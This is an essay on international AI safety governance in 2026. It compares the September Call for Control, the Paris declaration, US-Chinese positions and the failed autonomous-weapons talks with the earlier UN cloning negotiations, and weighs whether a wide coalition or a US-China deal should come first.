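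The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as well as loss of human control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare them. They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to accept independent evaluation. Macron's summary of the meeting included better sharing of alerts after serious incidents.

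The companies' promise to follow national standards is only as strict as those standards. The main thing the American government has asked of OpenAI and Anthropic is the voluntary accord of September. The companies also promised to have ways of shutting their systems down, but a company that can switch off a misbehaving model may still build a more powerful one. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

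The two governments' copies also differ by one word, "verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits it. The difference may be a clerical error, though verification is also the item governments would find hardest to agree on.

| Text | Supporters | Main content | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing, common standards, possibly an international institution | No |
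| Guterres's address, 22 September | UN Secretary-General | "Responsible pacing" | Not explicitly |
| Aguirre's statement, 24 September | Future of Life Institute | Licences, liability, exclusion from markets | Yes, for the most dangerous capabilities |
| White House accord, 29 September | AI companies and President Trump | Internal controls and audits | No |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 other groups | Shared evaluation methods and results, independent testing | No |

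Only the campaigners wanted to stop anything, and even Aguirre singled out self-improving AI rather than asking for a halt to all frontier development.

Five of the six governments that signed in Paris had also signed in September. The other 15 of the 20 September signatories, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, did not sign in Paris. Similarly, most of the original sponsors of the 2001 cloning resolution did not sponsor the narrow mandate a year later. The drop in Paris may mean much less, because Macron's meeting was small and the declaration remained open for signature.

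### American and Chinese terms

The American government objects more to foreign control of AI than to control itself. In June it used export rules against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that users in Europe had abruptly lost access because of a purely American decision, which Europe had no say in and could not appeal. The American government clearly thinks that some AI models are dangerous enough to restrict.

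Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, so the United States was at least willing to listen. Støre was less hopeful, telling Zeff and colleagues that he heard the American president saying only one thing mattered, "beating China in the competition".

China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China sounds more willing than the United States, but nobody has yet tested its position. A government can safely accept oversight in principle while its main rival refuses, because no inspections will follow. China did not join the September call, which proposed building on UN mechanisms. It may have been reluctant to join a project that Western leaders had started among themselves.

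The United States and China disagree about who should oversee restrictions on AI, and they have not yet seriously discussed what to restrict. Trump refuses a UN scheme, and China is very unlikely to submit to the American-led body that the heads of the AI companies prefer. After a series of international AI meetings that summer, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two governments as moving further apart.

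### A veto in the talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on a different AI treaty, covering autonomous weapons, failed that November. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted the convention's review conference to give them a mandate to negotiate it. More than 70 states had declared in September that they were ready to start negotiations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored a forum in New York to build support. Belgium and the Philippines had been on opposite sides in the cloning talks. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher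 Musa, said that rules would have to assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests.

The conference agreed only to continue discussions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. He did not name the governments that had refused. The most likely are Russia, which has long opposed a binding treaty, and the United States, India and Israel, which resisted one in earlier rounds.

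Tegmark said the "vast majority" of countries wanted negotiations immediately. The convention has about 130 members, so 70 signatures would be just over half. More governments probably want a treaty eventually, but that doesn't mean they are ready to negotiate one this year, as the sponsors of the first cloning resolution found with their own proposal.

These talks also weaken one argument for forcing a vote on cloning in 2002, that opponents would have found it harder to delay a treaty once a text existed. The weapons negotiators already had an agreed outline of what a treaty might contain, and Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, urged states not to waste it, but the objectors still blocked the next step.

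Tegmark wants supporters to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. They could also negotiate outside the UN. Canada did this for landmines in the 1990s and Norway for cluster bombs a decade later, both after frustration with the same weapons convention. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

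Those treaties made the weapons less acceptable and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia have since left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which never joined. All three signed the September call on AI, and they know from recent experience that a promise can become too risky to keep when a powerful neighbour has not made it.

### Who could block an agreement

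The American and Chinese governments could obstruct an international AI institution without a formal veto, because most of the leading companies are in their countries. The General Assembly could set up such an institution by majority vote, but its inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas or Guizhou without the host government's permission. Both governments also have a veto in the Security Council.

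Some countries that signed the September call have more influence than their size suggests. The Netherlands, which signed in September and again in Paris, could slow the growth of computing power almost everywhere by refusing export licences to the chip-machine maker ASML. This would affect only new chips and would probably cause a serious quarrel with Washington. Japan and South Korea are also essential to the chip industry, but neither signed the September call.

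The companies are a new kind of participant. In the cloning talks, governments represented their scientists, and no laboratory could make commitments at the UN independently of its government. Four of the ten companies that signed in Paris have their headquarters in the United States, whose government did not sign. Company signatures are useful because the signers run the AI systems, but they are also easy to withdraw. A company under pressure from a rival that promised nothing in Paris, such as Google or Meta, would have a reason to withdraw.

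### The search for a swing bloc

The Islamic states were the swing bloc in the 2003 cloning talks. Four of them signed the September call on AI: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Religion does not divide governments over AI as it did over embryos, so the Islamic states have less reason to act together.

The developing countries of the Group of 77 would matter most in a General Assembly vote, because the group now has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the UN. China has courted these countries for years, and more than 140 states sponsored its 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries to develop and use AI. Støre and Stubb evidently had them in mind too, since the leaders' call warns against widening the gap in access to AI and promises expertise to every region. Görgen nevertheless describes the governments of the global South as watching from the sidelines.

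A proposal for testing, with help for countries that lack experts, could attract many of these governments. They might find a halt harder to accept, because a limit on training could look like another way for rich countries to withhold technology. India made that complaint during the cloning talks. Campaigners could answer that a halt would also stop the leading countries from pulling further ahead and that everyone could keep using existing models, but they would have to offer something besides safety.

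As with cloning, votes in the Assembly would decide less than ratification. The governments worth winning over are those with large markets, some AI industry of their own and no settled policy on a treaty. The United Kingdom, Japan and India fit this description best. France also fits it, although it has already signed in Paris. Its absence in September probably had little to do with the call's content.

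The British position is the most open. Stanciuc reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the September call but said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. On 12 November his government and Norway's issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance. Burnham may be staying out of the Nordic project so he can present himself to Washington and Beijing as a neutral host.

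### What small states gain

Iceland and Moldova have no frontier AI company to restrain, so they gave up almost nothing by signing the call. Many governments that supported the comprehensive cloning ban also had almost nothing to give up. But the research those governments wanted to stop was in other countries and barely affected their own citizens, while people in Iceland and Moldova already use American AI models and would suffer from an attack that used those models.

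An agreement could give small countries test results that they could not produce themselves, and early warning of serious incidents. It might also give them a say over a technology that they now only receive. The Dutch government wants international agreements and plans to depend less on other countries, according to NL Digital Government's description of its international AI strategy. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed the September call, and the eight governments have also issued a joint statement about relying on too few digital suppliers. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), Norway will make frontier AI its main subject when it chairs the group's digital cooperation in 2027.

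Wanting safer AI from abroad can conflict with wanting independence. A country needs good relations with foreign AI companies to get safer AI from them, but to gain independence it may support local companies and resist rules that hold them back. Canada, France and the Netherlands want both and have not yet had to choose.

### Washington and Beijing first, or a wide coalition?

Some people think that the United States and China must agree before other countries' signatures can matter. The draft treaty of 2025 takes this approach and gives the two governments joint control. The argument is that they have the leading companies, and neither will stop while it expects the other to continue. A treaty signed by every other country would have the same weakness as a comprehensive cloning ban without the United Kingdom, China or Japan.

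The United States and China may not start talking seriously until after a disaster. In the meantime, a wide coalition could agree on tests, train evaluators and decide what counts as a serious incident, all of which an eventual deal between the two countries would need. Carney's proposal for a "technology stability" body sounds like the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot force a country to do anything, but governments have turned many of its standards for banks into law.

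A coalition could also restrict access to its markets. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The European Commission's signature in September may matter more for this purpose than any single government's, because the Commission enforces EU law that already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

By restricting market access, the coalition could probably get AI companies to accept testing. It could get them to halt only if it included nearly all of their customers or the ban also bound their rivals. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has sales of $40 billion a year, a quarter of them in coalition countries. If testing and audits cost $500 million a year, the company will pay, because refusing would cost it $10 billion in sales. But if the coalition demands that the company stop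 training better models while its rivals carry on, complying might lose it most of its customers everywhere within a couple of years, so it would do better to give up the $10 billion. The result holds for other figures as long as testing is cheap and falling behind is ruinous.

Excluding a company also does not restrict the models it uses only internally. A laboratory could withdraw its products from Europe and continue its most dangerous research in California. The coalition would also be refusing products that its own hospitals, banks and armed forces use. The export decision in June cut Europe off from only two models, and access returned within three weeks, but it showed that the United States can also deny access.

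Which countries should join first therefore depends on what governments want. A wide coalition can begin testing and incident reporting without the United States and China, and several of the leading American companies have already agreed to take part. A halt would require both governments to join first, or at least at the same time as everyone else. Both will meet with the European Union, India and Japan at the G20 under the British presidency. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block an agreement there as easily as anywhere else.
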